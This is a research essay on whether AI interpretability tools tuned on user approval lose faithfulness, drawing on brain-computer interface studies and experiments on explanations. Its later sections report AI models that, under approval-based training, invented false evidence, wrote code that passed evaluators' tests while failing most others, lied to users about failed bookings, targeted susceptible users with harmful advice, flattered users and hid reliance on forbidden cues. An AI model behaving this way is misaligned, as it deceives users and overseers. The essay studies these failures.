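Suppose a user tries to say "call my brother", and the signal favours "brother" over "mother" by 3 to 2. If the language model gives "mother" four times the probability of "brother", the combined scores are 3 for "brother" and 8 for "mother". The screen will show "call my mother", and no one can tell from that sentence that the signal favoured "brother".

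Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech interfaces, warn that strong language models can hide decoding errors behind plausible continuations. They summarize earlier results from a person who could no longer articulate speech and worked with a 50-word vocabulary. The system classified 47.1% of single words correctly. When it decoded whole sentences with a language model, the median word error rate was 25.6%, so roughly three words in four were correct. These figures come from different tests, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the language model added, but it suggests that the contribution was large.

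Researchers disagree most about systems said to turn scalp recordings into unrestricted text. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that these systems' apparent success may partly come from the language model's predictions of likely text, from memorised material, or from teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words while the model predicts the next one. They call for ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They also warn that co-adaptation can obscure what a system is decoding.

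People who use a speech interface can at least catch wrong words, as the man in Card and colleagues' study did. If the language model guesses correctly, the user has little reason to object, but guessing causes trouble when they want to say something unusual. A language model that also learned from a user's past sentences would get better at guessing the usual ones, and accuracy would rise even if the decoder got no better at reading brain activity.

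Li and colleagues' comparison with a text-only model showed that activation verbalisers have a similar weakness. People who read a verbaliser's descriptions usually cannot catch its errors. They are also often looking for something unusual, such as a hidden motive, and a language model's expectations are least likely to be right in unusual cases.

### Three ways a tuned tool can seem to improve

Suppose an auditor completes more investigations after using a tuned interpretability tool for several months. The tool may have become better at describing the target model. The auditor may have learned more about the model or about what the tool's phrases tend to mean. Or the tool may have learned what the auditor expects, so the auditor accepts its explanations and closes investigations sooner. The number of completed investigations would rise in all three cases.

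Interpretability researchers have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can save the target model's activations and every version of the tool, then run the old and new versions on identical activations. They still need to know the right answers, and for that they can use planted truths, which are facts or behaviours they have deliberately trained into a target model.

Even an accuracy score based on planted truths is not enough by itself. Suppose researchers prepare 100 yes-or-no questions about such a model and ask the auditor to write down an expected answer to each before seeing any explanation. The auditor is right about 90 and wrong about 10. With invented numbers, the tool's correct answers might look like this:

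| | Where the auditor was right (90) | Where the auditor was wrong (10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| After tuning, if the tool reads the model better | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| After tuning, if the tool has learned the auditor's expectations | 81 | 1 | 82 |

Both tuned tools score 82, so the total does not distinguish them. The tool in the last row simply agrees with the auditor 90% of the time, and it gains accuracy because the auditor is usually right. But it has become almost useless for correcting the auditor's mistakes, which is a large part of why an auditor needs it.

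Researchers can therefore tell these two tools apart by measuring accuracy on questions where the user's prior expectation was wrong. A tool that has learned the user's expectations will get worse on these questions while improving on others, whereas one that interprets the model better should improve on them too, or at least get no worse. Researchers have to record the expectations before each test, because users who have already seen the tool's explanations may have come to believe its mistakes.

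Researchers can test whether the auditor has learned by giving the auditor the original, untuned tool and a fresh set of questions, then comparing the answers with those from the first day. If the new questions are no easier, any improvement must come from the auditor. A test without any tool would show whether the auditor has learned about the target model itself or only how to interpret the tool.

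More than one of these changes can happen at once, as in the loan example, where the officer improved while the tool got worse. Researchers would therefore need to test the user and the tool separately, and include plenty of questions that users are likely to get wrong. With only ten such questions, they would notice a fall from seven correct answers to one, but a fall to five could easily be chance.

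## Whether users notice when the output no longer depends on the signal

Testing the user and the tool separately takes time and requires planted truths. Developers could do less of this testing if users noticed on their own that a tool's explanations no longer depended on the target model. Brain-computer interface researchers have studied a more extreme version of this failure, in which the output has no connection to the user's brain.

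### A hand that nobody controlled

Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, fitted 36 people with a cap of electrodes and projected a virtual hand onto the table between their real ones. They told participants that the cap would let a computer recognise when they imagined the virtual hand closing, but the cap was not connected. When a cue appeared, participants imagined the hand making a fist, and the software closed it on a random 80% of the cued trials, regardless of what they were imagining.

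This went on for ten blocks of 20 trials, half for the virtual hand and half for the participant's real hands. Participants then rated several statements on a seven-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The median answer was one step below the strongest agreement, both for controlling the virtual hand and for feeling that it belonged to them. Only 7 of the 36 gave a neutral or negative answer about control. Bashford and Mehring think some of those seven may have realised that the hand was not responding to them.

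The researchers also measured participants' skin conductance, which rises when people feel threatened. At four points they played a cracking sound and showed the virtual hand with broken fingers. The skin response was much stronger during the fake control than in the blocks before and after it, when participants imagined the same thing but knew they had no control. It was also stronger after ten blocks of fake control than after two, so the illusion grew with exposure. This response measures ownership, or how much the hand felt like part of the body, rather than control. People who felt more ownership also tended to feel more control, but the researchers asked about control only once, at the end.

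Eight participants later returned for a session in which they knew from the start that they had no control, and none of them reported the illusion. To experience it, participants therefore had to believe that the system worked as well as see the hand move on cue.

Most people were fooled because a working interface that is right 80% of the time and a disconnected one that moves the hand on 80% of cues look the same to someone who tries on every trial. A user could tell them apart by ignoring some cues. Suppose a working decoder would close the hand by mistake on 20% of trials when the user imagined nothing. If the user ignored three cues, the hand would be 64 times as likely to close on all three with the disconnected interface (0.8³ against 0.2³). But participants had been told to imagine the movement at every cue and had no reason to suspect that the interface was disconnected.

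People notice some faults. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which a delay of a second or more weakened the sense of control. When a cursor moved opposite to the direction people had trained for, their sense of control fell from 84% to 34%. Both faults contradict what the user expected. A tool that has learned its users' expectations would rarely contradict them, so users would have little to notice.

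### Flattering feedback for beginners and experts

A partly false output might still help if it kept users motivated. In *Biased feedback in brain-computer interfaces*, Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup (2010) asked 11 people to steer a falling ball into a left or right basket by imagining moving their left or right hand. On most trials the software secretly pushed the ball toward the correct basket or the wrong one, either weakly or strongly. The researchers scored the decoder's real output, which participants never saw.

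Average accuracy was about 68% whichever way the software pushed the ball. But people who did well with accurate feedback tended to do worse when it was distorted, while those near chance tended to do better. In the weaker sessions, accuracy was 54.4% with accurate feedback and 61.8% with feedback most biased in the user's favor. Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup suggest that skilled users rely on accurate feedback to correct themselves, whereas beginners who get it see random movement and become discouraged. They call this interpretation speculative.

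The result may be partly due to chance. Each session had only 36 trials of each kind, so luck would typically move a score by about 8 percentage points. Sessions chosen because they scored badly with accurate feedback tend to score better under any other condition, and sessions that scored well tend to score worse. This could explain why accuracy in the weaker sessions also rose, to 59.0%, when the software pushed the ball strongly toward the wrong basket.

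Later evidence is mixed. In *Effect of biased feedback on motor imagery learning in BCI-teleoperation system*, Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2014) had 16 beginners control a robot's hands, and in one condition faked a 90% success rate for the first half of the session. In the second half, with real feedback, the beginners' brain patterns for left and right became easier to tell apart than after honest feedback, though that analysis excluded three people as outliers. The beginners' accuracy did not improve significantly. Alimardani and colleagues cite another study in which discouraging feedback helped people learn more.

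If flattery does affect beginners and skilled users differently, an interpretability tool should treat them differently. An expert uses each answer to decide what to ask next, so an answer shaped to please would misdirect the investigation. A beginner who cannot yet interpret the answers has less skill to disrupt and may need encouragement to continue. But the ball game could encourage beginners without teaching them anything false about the world, whereas a flattering explanation would give them false beliefs about the target model, which they might keep as they became more skilled. It would be safer for the tool to encourage them about their progress without changing its explanations to please them.

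### When nobody can confirm the answer

Participants in these experiments at least knew what they had been trying to do. Validation is harder when users cannot report errors, as a dispute over communication with paralysed patients shows. The dispute did not involve co-adaptation or drift, but the researchers had to establish what a signal meant without being able to ask the patients.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can eventually take away all muscle control, including control of the eyes, and leave a person completely locked in. In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that four people in this state could answer yes-or-no questions by thinking the answer. Their system used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They reported that it correctly classified about 70% of the responses to questions whose answers they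 already knew.

Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the team's published data and found no significant difference between "yes" and "no" responses. A classifier trained on the data averaged 49.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did not do significantly better than chance on any of 42 days.

Spüler traced part of the disagreement to a statistical error. The original analysis averaged the responses over trials and sessions, then treated the 20 measurement channels as independent. But the channels recorded very similar signals, so the test greatly underestimated the uncertainty. To demonstrate this, Spüler shuffled the trials randomly, which made the "yes" and "no" groups meaningless, and applied the original test. All ten shuffles produced a significant difference.

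The reanalysis was limited because the team had not released all its data or fully described its classifier. Spüler also could not explain how the team had achieved accuracies above 70% during live use. The team defended its work in a reply. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary on the dispute, Scherer (2019) suggests that different classifier settings were probably one of the main reasons for the different results, and warns that confirmation bias can make researchers too optimistic about new evidence. With only ten trials of each answer, even an accuracy just below 80% could be due to chance.

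Two institutions also investigated the research after Spüler alleged misconduct in 2018. In June 2019, a University of Tübingen committee found misconduct by both Birbaumer and Chaudhary. According to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the committee's concerns included selective and missing data. That September, the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, also found misconduct. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* states that the two had not filmed all the examinations, contrary to the paper, and had left out much of the data without making this clear. The DFG did not rule on whether the patients could communicate.

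*PLOS Biology* withdrew the paper in December 2019. Its notice, *Retraction* (2019), records that the authors declined to sign and stood by their data, analyses and conclusions. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022. Under the settlement, the DFG ended its sanctions in January 2023, and both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures properly. The court made no final finding on the alleged misconduct, and each side kept its own view.

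Some of the same researchers published stronger evidence that year, using a different method. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes one man with ALS who had electrodes implanted in his brain. The system turned the firing rate of some of his neurons into a tone, which he learned to raise or lower to match a target. In the blocks before spelling, he matched 86.6% of 5,700 targets. He then used high and low tones to answer "yes" or "no" as a synthetic voice offered him letters.

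The researchers usually let the patient spell only after he had matched at least 80% of the targets that day. On the first three days they also had him copy words, and he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. When he spelled freely, three observers independently judged whether the result made sense. It did on 44 of the 107 days on which he used the speller. He spelled about one character a minute, and asked for his head to be raised and for a particular band's album. He could still confirm a message only through the same device, but the researchers could check the device against targets whose right answers did not depend on how they read his messages. The study covers only one person, and it does not show that the earlier method worked.

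In tests of interpretability tools, planted truths can serve the same purpose as the tone targets, provided that researchers also check that their statistics show no effect in shuffled data.

### Explanations that contain no information

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that an empty reason can work as well as a real one. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher with only five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people waiting at a library photocopier. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher claimed to be "in a rush", 94% agreed, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

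Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with an app that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups and asked them to plan a diet for someone who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw placebo explanations, for instance that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The two groups with explanations gave similar ratings for their trust in the app and their understanding of it, mostly higher than those from the group without explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. The groups were too small for firm conclusions.

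A larger study compared people's satisfaction with what they learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security. After each practice problem, a useful explanation might point out that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The placebo version stated that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". In a later test without explanations, the average errors were:

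| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People who had seen the placebo explanations did no better than those who had seen none, yet they were as satisfied with the AI assistant as people who had seen useful ones. Tuning this assistant on such satisfaction ratings would therefore not favor useful explanations over placebos.

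Other results are more encouraging. Participants who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice and thought the explanations had helped them more, so some of their ratings were informative. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study in which meaningful and meaningless heatmaps affected users' confidence differently, and two in which placebo explanations worked when people thought they came from a human but not when people thought they came from a machine. In another study, people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. A tool that regularly tested its users might therefore collect better ratings.

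Explanations can also mislead when they contain plenty of true information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds high, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

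The researchers showed 83 people eight of the model's predictions with different amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail. People who saw the most, including charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. They were also more satisfied with the explanations. Of those who saw the least detail, 43% mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its decisions, and checking each statement would not have helped because every statement was true.

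### Whether people detect wrong explanations

People often correct an AI's answer when they have independent evidence, but explanations can make them correct it less. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, along with an AI's score for each. Three of the scores were 40% too low. Participants partly corrected these, but those who also saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

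Wrong explanations are harder to detect when people have no such evidence. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to learn how a simulated AI sorted graphs into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each graph that the AI had supposedly used. The highlighting was exactly right for some participants, but for others only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true region. After 20 practice trials with the AI's answers, participants predicted its answers for 20 new graphs.

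Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, with no clear difference between 85% and 100%. The more important result for adaptive tools is that participants' ratings afterwards were related to how well they could predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but if it holds more widely, ratings stop being informative when explanations start to go wrong, which is when developers would most need them. Some participants also predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, so the weakness in Kim and colleagues' prediction test shows up in practice.

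People who read a language model's written reasoning may not be able to tell which steps depend on which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the reasoning that two models wrote out before answering simple maths problems and deleted one sentence at a time to see which later sentences changed. They then asked 80 graduates which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

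In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might well have chosen an earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the original problem also gave the distance. The test is therefore demanding and rather artificial. A reader who picks the wrong sentence may still understand the mathematics, but is not detecting what the model's next step depended on, which a faithful explanation has to describe.

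People who examine explanations tend to judge them by what they already believe. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a study of explanations for a model that detects fake reviews, participants evaluated the explanations carefully but accepted the ones that fitted their own rules of thumb. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which an AI gave a correct answer with a flawed explanation. Most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the AI. They were more likely to question the AI's judgement when a visual explanation and a written one conflicted. This suggests that showing independent explanations side by side could make errors easier to notice.

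Some users may not look closely enough to judge. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports an initial assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, which the data analysis showed was wrong.

### Whether experts would do better

Most of these participants were members of the public who had no way to investigate the system. Interpretability researchers know that their tools can fail, and they can run experiments. For example, they can give a verbaliser activations from an unrelated text and see whether its description changes, much as someone with the virtual hand could have ignored a cue. This test would quickly expose a tool that had lost all connection to the target model, which is a strong reason not to treat the virtual hand as a direct model of what would happen in an interpretability lab.

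Testing a tool with activations from a different text is less convincing when only part of its output has stopped depending on the activations. Suppose a verbaliser takes the topic of its description from the activations but bases the model's supposed motive on what users have liked before. The topic would change with the new activations, so the tool would pass the test. Researchers would have to test the motive separately, for example with target models trained to have different motives, and they would need to suspect a problem first.

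Expertise in AI also doesn't help much without such a test. In the study by Levy and colleagues, people with AI experience did no better than others. All the participants in the meal-planning study had a background in IT, and the placebo explanations still seemed to work on them. Correll and colleagues cite research in which even people who described themselves as AI experts regularly misinterpreted explanation methods. However, knowledge of the subject, rather than of the model, can help. Baer and colleagues describe a study of bird identification in which incorrect explanations did the most harm to people who knew little about birds.

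The locked-in dispute supports both sides of this argument. Specialists ran the original study using questions whose answers they knew, and still published the statistical error. Another specialist exposed it by shuffling the data. That required access to the data and a reason to doubt the result, which a tool's everyday users may not have.

Experiments by experts would also protect an adaptive tool only if the results affected how it was tuned. If researchers rate fifty explanations but test only one, the tool will learn mostly from how the other forty-nine sounded.

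## Whether tuning for approval parts from accuracy

Experiments can partly show what a tool learns from ratings that nobody checks. In most experiments so far, approval rose more than accuracy, though accuracy did not always fall. Most of the experiments measured people's decisions or whether answers were correct, and only a few measured whether explanations were faithful to a model.

### Choosing explanations by what people like

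In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) asked people to direct a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, the software recommended a turn and gave its reason as a sentence, a picture with the important parts highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Participants had learned to spot these by their reasons, which mentioned something irrelevant, such as last night's rain or the president's motorcade. After each turn, participants said whether they wanted more explanations in that format.

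In a first study with 30 people, participants ranked sentences highest and decision trees lowest. They accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures, but were least likely to make several mistakes in a row when using decision trees. There was no sign that people did best with the format they personally preferred.

The second study, with 60 people, compared five ways of choosing the format. The software could follow a participant's ratings, favour the formats with which that person had made the fewest wrong turns, balance the two, choose at random, or always use sentences. The balance worked like this:

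chance of showing a format = λ × (chance based on ratings) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on wrong turns)

The software set λ to its estimated probability that the participant would turn correctly. When λ was 0.9, the format depended mostly on ratings, and when it was 0.1, mostly on the participant's past mistakes.

Each participant drove three routes with the balanced strategy and three with one of the others. The strategy that followed people's ratings received more positive ratings during the drive than the balanced one, but people using it also accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes.

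Looking back after they had driven into the roadblocks, participants tended to say that the balance had suited them better, although this difference was not statistically significant. When there are consequences to see, ratings that people give after seeing them may therefore be a better approval signal than ratings they give on the spot.

Silva and colleagues also noticed one reason people accepted bad advice. When the goal lay to the left and the software wrongly recommended turning left, some participants turned left even when they had recognised that the reason it gave was invalid. They already expected to go that way and hoped the advice would be right this time.

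The evidence is thin because only 12 people compared the ratings strategy with the balance. The researchers ran 20 significance tests across the four comparisons, so about one would probably have looked significant by chance. Five did, none of them by a wide margin. Every comparison was with the balance, so the study also doesn't show whether following people's ratings was worse than choosing at random.

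The software in the study also differs from an interpretability tool. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the software only chose between formats. It knew the right turn at every junction, and the balance depended on that knowledge. But if the result holds up, it suggests that even shallow adaptation can be risky, since the ratings controlled only the format.

### Convincing people without being right

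In 2024, two research groups tuned the model that writes the text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model to score well on a reward that imitates human approval.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

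For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the public's choices between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because the students usually wrote only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before tuning | Wrong outputs approved after tuning |
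|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, choices between replies | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, 58.5% of the evaluators' judgements were wrong after tuning, up from 42.9% and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The evaluators had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after tuning and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

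When it defended a wrong answer, the tuned model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also tuned models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and these models misled evaluators far less than those tuned with the imitation rewards. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not the tuning method, caused the problem. But the question-answering model tuned with the perfect reward gave unconvincing arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves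 as unsure even though its answers had improved. An interpretability tool trained only on an anchor could have the same problem.

The question task is less representative because, according to the paper's summary of its training data, the model received the question and the two answers but not the passage. If so, it could not have quoted honest evidence, and it had less opportunity to earn approval by being right. An activation verbaliser is in a similar position when the activation doesn't contain what the user wants to know. The programming task doesn't have this problem, because the model had the full description of what the program should do.

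### Learning whom to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and only the chatbot could see the error. Users tended to respond badly when told of an error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

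In another setting, users described personal problems. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behave badly only with them. Similar behaviour would be hard to detect in an adaptive interpretability tool. If the tool's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points for the 2% of auditors who most liked reassurance and stayed the same for everyone else, its average accuracy would fall by only one point.

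Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbots' scores on standard safety tests.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, usually by claiming that the behaviour was good for the user. Training had never rewarded the reasoning. Tuning a model's answers for approval may therefore distort even explanations that nobody has rated.

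No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings in which bad behaviour was likely to be rewarded. The experiments show what a model can learn from flawed feedback, but they don't measure how often real users would give it.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to users on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions.

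The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. Its checks before release did not include a specific test for flattery.

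OpenAI gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, which included updates to the model's memory and fresher data. The case concerns a chatbot's manner rather than explanations of a model, but it is still the best evidence that a developer can add real users' approval to training, see encouraging results and miss the harm until after release. OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of flattery in this model for some time.

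### Why a judge needs more than the text

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured faithfulness more directly, in the reasoning that a language model writes out along with its answer. They argue that a judge who sees only the text cannot favour a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one with the same wording. For example, if one model solves a maths problem and another copies the answer from a solution in its prompt and then makes up the same steps, the judge has to give both the same score.

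The situation is worse if the instructions forbid copying. A model that copies loses marks for breaking the rule if its output discloses the copying, but gets full marks if it doesn't. Tuning on those scores will reward concealment, even though nobody intended that.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this on two tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the first, the model answered algebra problems with a "maths book" in its prompt that contained the solution, along with instructions not to use that solution. In the second, it chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about, say, a toolmaker, with instructions not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

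To find out what the model had relied on, the researchers ran each problem again without the cue, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present and did not mention the cue in its reasoning. Before any tuning, the solution in the prompt raised accuracy on the algebra problems by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned it differed by only 1.6 points.

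The researchers first had a reward model pick the best of 16 responses. On the algebra problems with the solution present, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and the share of explanations that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. These figures are weak evidence of more hidden copying, because accuracy also rose when the solution was missing, and the gap between the two conditions shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. The cue's effect on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7 points.

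They then tuned the model itself. For each problem, they ranked ten responses with a reward model and tuned the model to favor the highest-ranked response over the lowest-ranked. They did this with two reward models, one small and one large.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested a repair. If removing the cue changed the model's answer from the correct or stereotypical one, they added a sentence to the response before the reward model scored it, stating that the model had used the cue. They added the sentence whether or not the explanation had already admitted this, so the model gained much less by hiding it. These are the shares of unfaithful explanations when the model gave its single most likely response:

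| | Algebra | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Tuned with the small reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Small reward model with the repair | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Tuned with the large reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Large reward model with the repair | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Tuning without the repair made explanations clearly less faithful in only one of these four cases, the pronoun task with the large reward model. The effect on algebra was larger when the researchers sampled 16 responses and took the majority answer. The share of unfaithful explanations then rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. On the same measure, tuning with the small reward model cut the unfaithful share on the pronoun task from 14.1% to 9.8%, so the effect of tuning depended on what the particular reward model favored.

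The repair helped in most cases but left more than a fifth of the algebra explanations unfaithful. It works somewhat like an anchor, because it gives the judge a fact about the model that the text might hide. But the researchers had to know in advance which cue to remove. A simpler version, which added the sentence whenever the answer changed in any way, did not reduce unfaithful algebra explanations with the large reward model.

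This setup also differs from an interpretability tool because the same model gave the answer and the explanation. The model could therefore become more faithful by relying less on the forbidden cue, whereas a separate tool cannot change what the target model does and can improve only by describing that model better.

### When approval and faithfulness rise together

The best evidence on the other side comes from recommendations. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, built a system called RecPIE that predicts how someone will rate a place on Google Maps. A language model reads the person's past visits and writes one reason why they might like the place and one why they might not. A second network, the recommender, reads both reasons along with other data and predicts the rating. The language model's reward depends on how close that prediction is:

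reward = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

A perfect prediction earns 1, and one that misses by 0.25 earns 0.8. Nobody rates the explanations during training.

People still liked RecPIE's explanations. In a study, 566 participants each imagined having visited a list of places and chose the most informative of five explanations for a new recommendation. They chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5% of the time and chose the one from a version whose language model had not learned from the recommender's accuracy 9.1% of the time.

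Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting places from a person's history. If an explanation correctly identifies the visits that mattered, deleting one of them should change the prediction more than deleting a visit it leaves out. For RecPIE, the change was 1.71 times as large, compared with 1.49 for the best of four competing systems and 1.04 for the worst. In a second test, they replaced one place in the history and checked whether the explanations changed most when the predictions did. RecPIE's correlation was 0.798, about the same as the best competitor's 0.801.

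So people can strongly prefer explanations that are at least as faithful as the alternatives. But approval here was a by-product of training on something else, so this is not an example of tuning for approval. Wang and colleagues also report faithfulness scores for RecPIE and its competitors but not for the version without the accuracy reward, which is the comparison that matters most for drift. We know that training with this reward made the explanations much more popular, but not whether it made them more faithful.

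RecPIE also has an advantage over most interpretability tools. Its recommender takes the explanation as input before making the prediction, so the explanation is part of the process it describes. A target model normally doesn't receive a verbaliser's description of it. RecPIE's training is closer to that of an autoencoder, in which a second model must use the description. But Wang and colleagues say that useful explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

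### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of drift would be to tune an activation-reading tool on users' ratings and track its faithfulness during the tuning. No such experiment seems to have been published. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, but they were far from exhaustive, and a company could have run one privately. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues built are trained on known answers, and autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, rather than on users' ratings.

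The closest experiment used ratings from another AI model rather than from users. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to reconstruct a short text from the activation at its end. The tool made eight attempts for each activation. A language model answered questions using only the attempted text, then scored the answers against the original. The tool learned from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring attempts, much as it would have if users had chosen between them.

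This judge had access to the original text, and the tool became more accurate. Its overall score on the questions rose from 0.458 to 0.608 after four rounds of tuning on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Training on preferences between outputs can therefore make an activation reader better if whoever states the preferences can see what is true.

The tool improved mainly on what the judge scored. In a test with another model, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the tool only for getting the general meaning of the text right. Its score for general meaning rose from 0.254 to 0.363, but a measure of how well names and numbers matched the original fell from 0.232 to 0.201. When they added that measure to the reward, it recovered almost fully, to 0.228, and the score for general meaning still rose, to 0.344.

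The losses were larger on one-sentence summaries of medical notes, a kind of text the tool had not trained on. After four rounds with the full reward, its score for identifying the patient's main complaint had risen from 0.38 to 0.51. But its accuracy on the patient's sex had fallen from 96% to 70%, the same as a model with no information about the patient, and its accuracy on age had fallen from 49% to 27%. Few of the training questions had been about such details.

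A developer who looked only at the main score would have seen steady progress and missed these losses. If an informed judge can cause them, users who don't know the correct answers could too, and would be less likely to notice.

A tool can also become less accurate during tuning for reasons other than approval. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders on auditing tasks such as working out whether a hint had misled a model. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of the auditing scores. To tell whether tuning on ratings had made a tool worse, researchers would need to compare it with one trained for equally long without ratings.

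### How far the other evidence carries over

Ferreira and colleagues' argument about judges carries over best because it applies to anyone who sees only a verbaliser's description. Such a user has less information than the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, who were misled even though they had the passage or could run the program.

It is less clear whether a verbaliser would learn the same tricks. The models in those studies had an answer to defend or a broken rule to hide, whereas a verbaliser describes another model and has nothing of its own to justify. It would gain approval by writing whatever readers find satisfying. Whether that lowers faithfulness depends on how approval correlates with faithfulness, as in the selection formula earlier, and nobody seems to have measured this for descriptions of activations.

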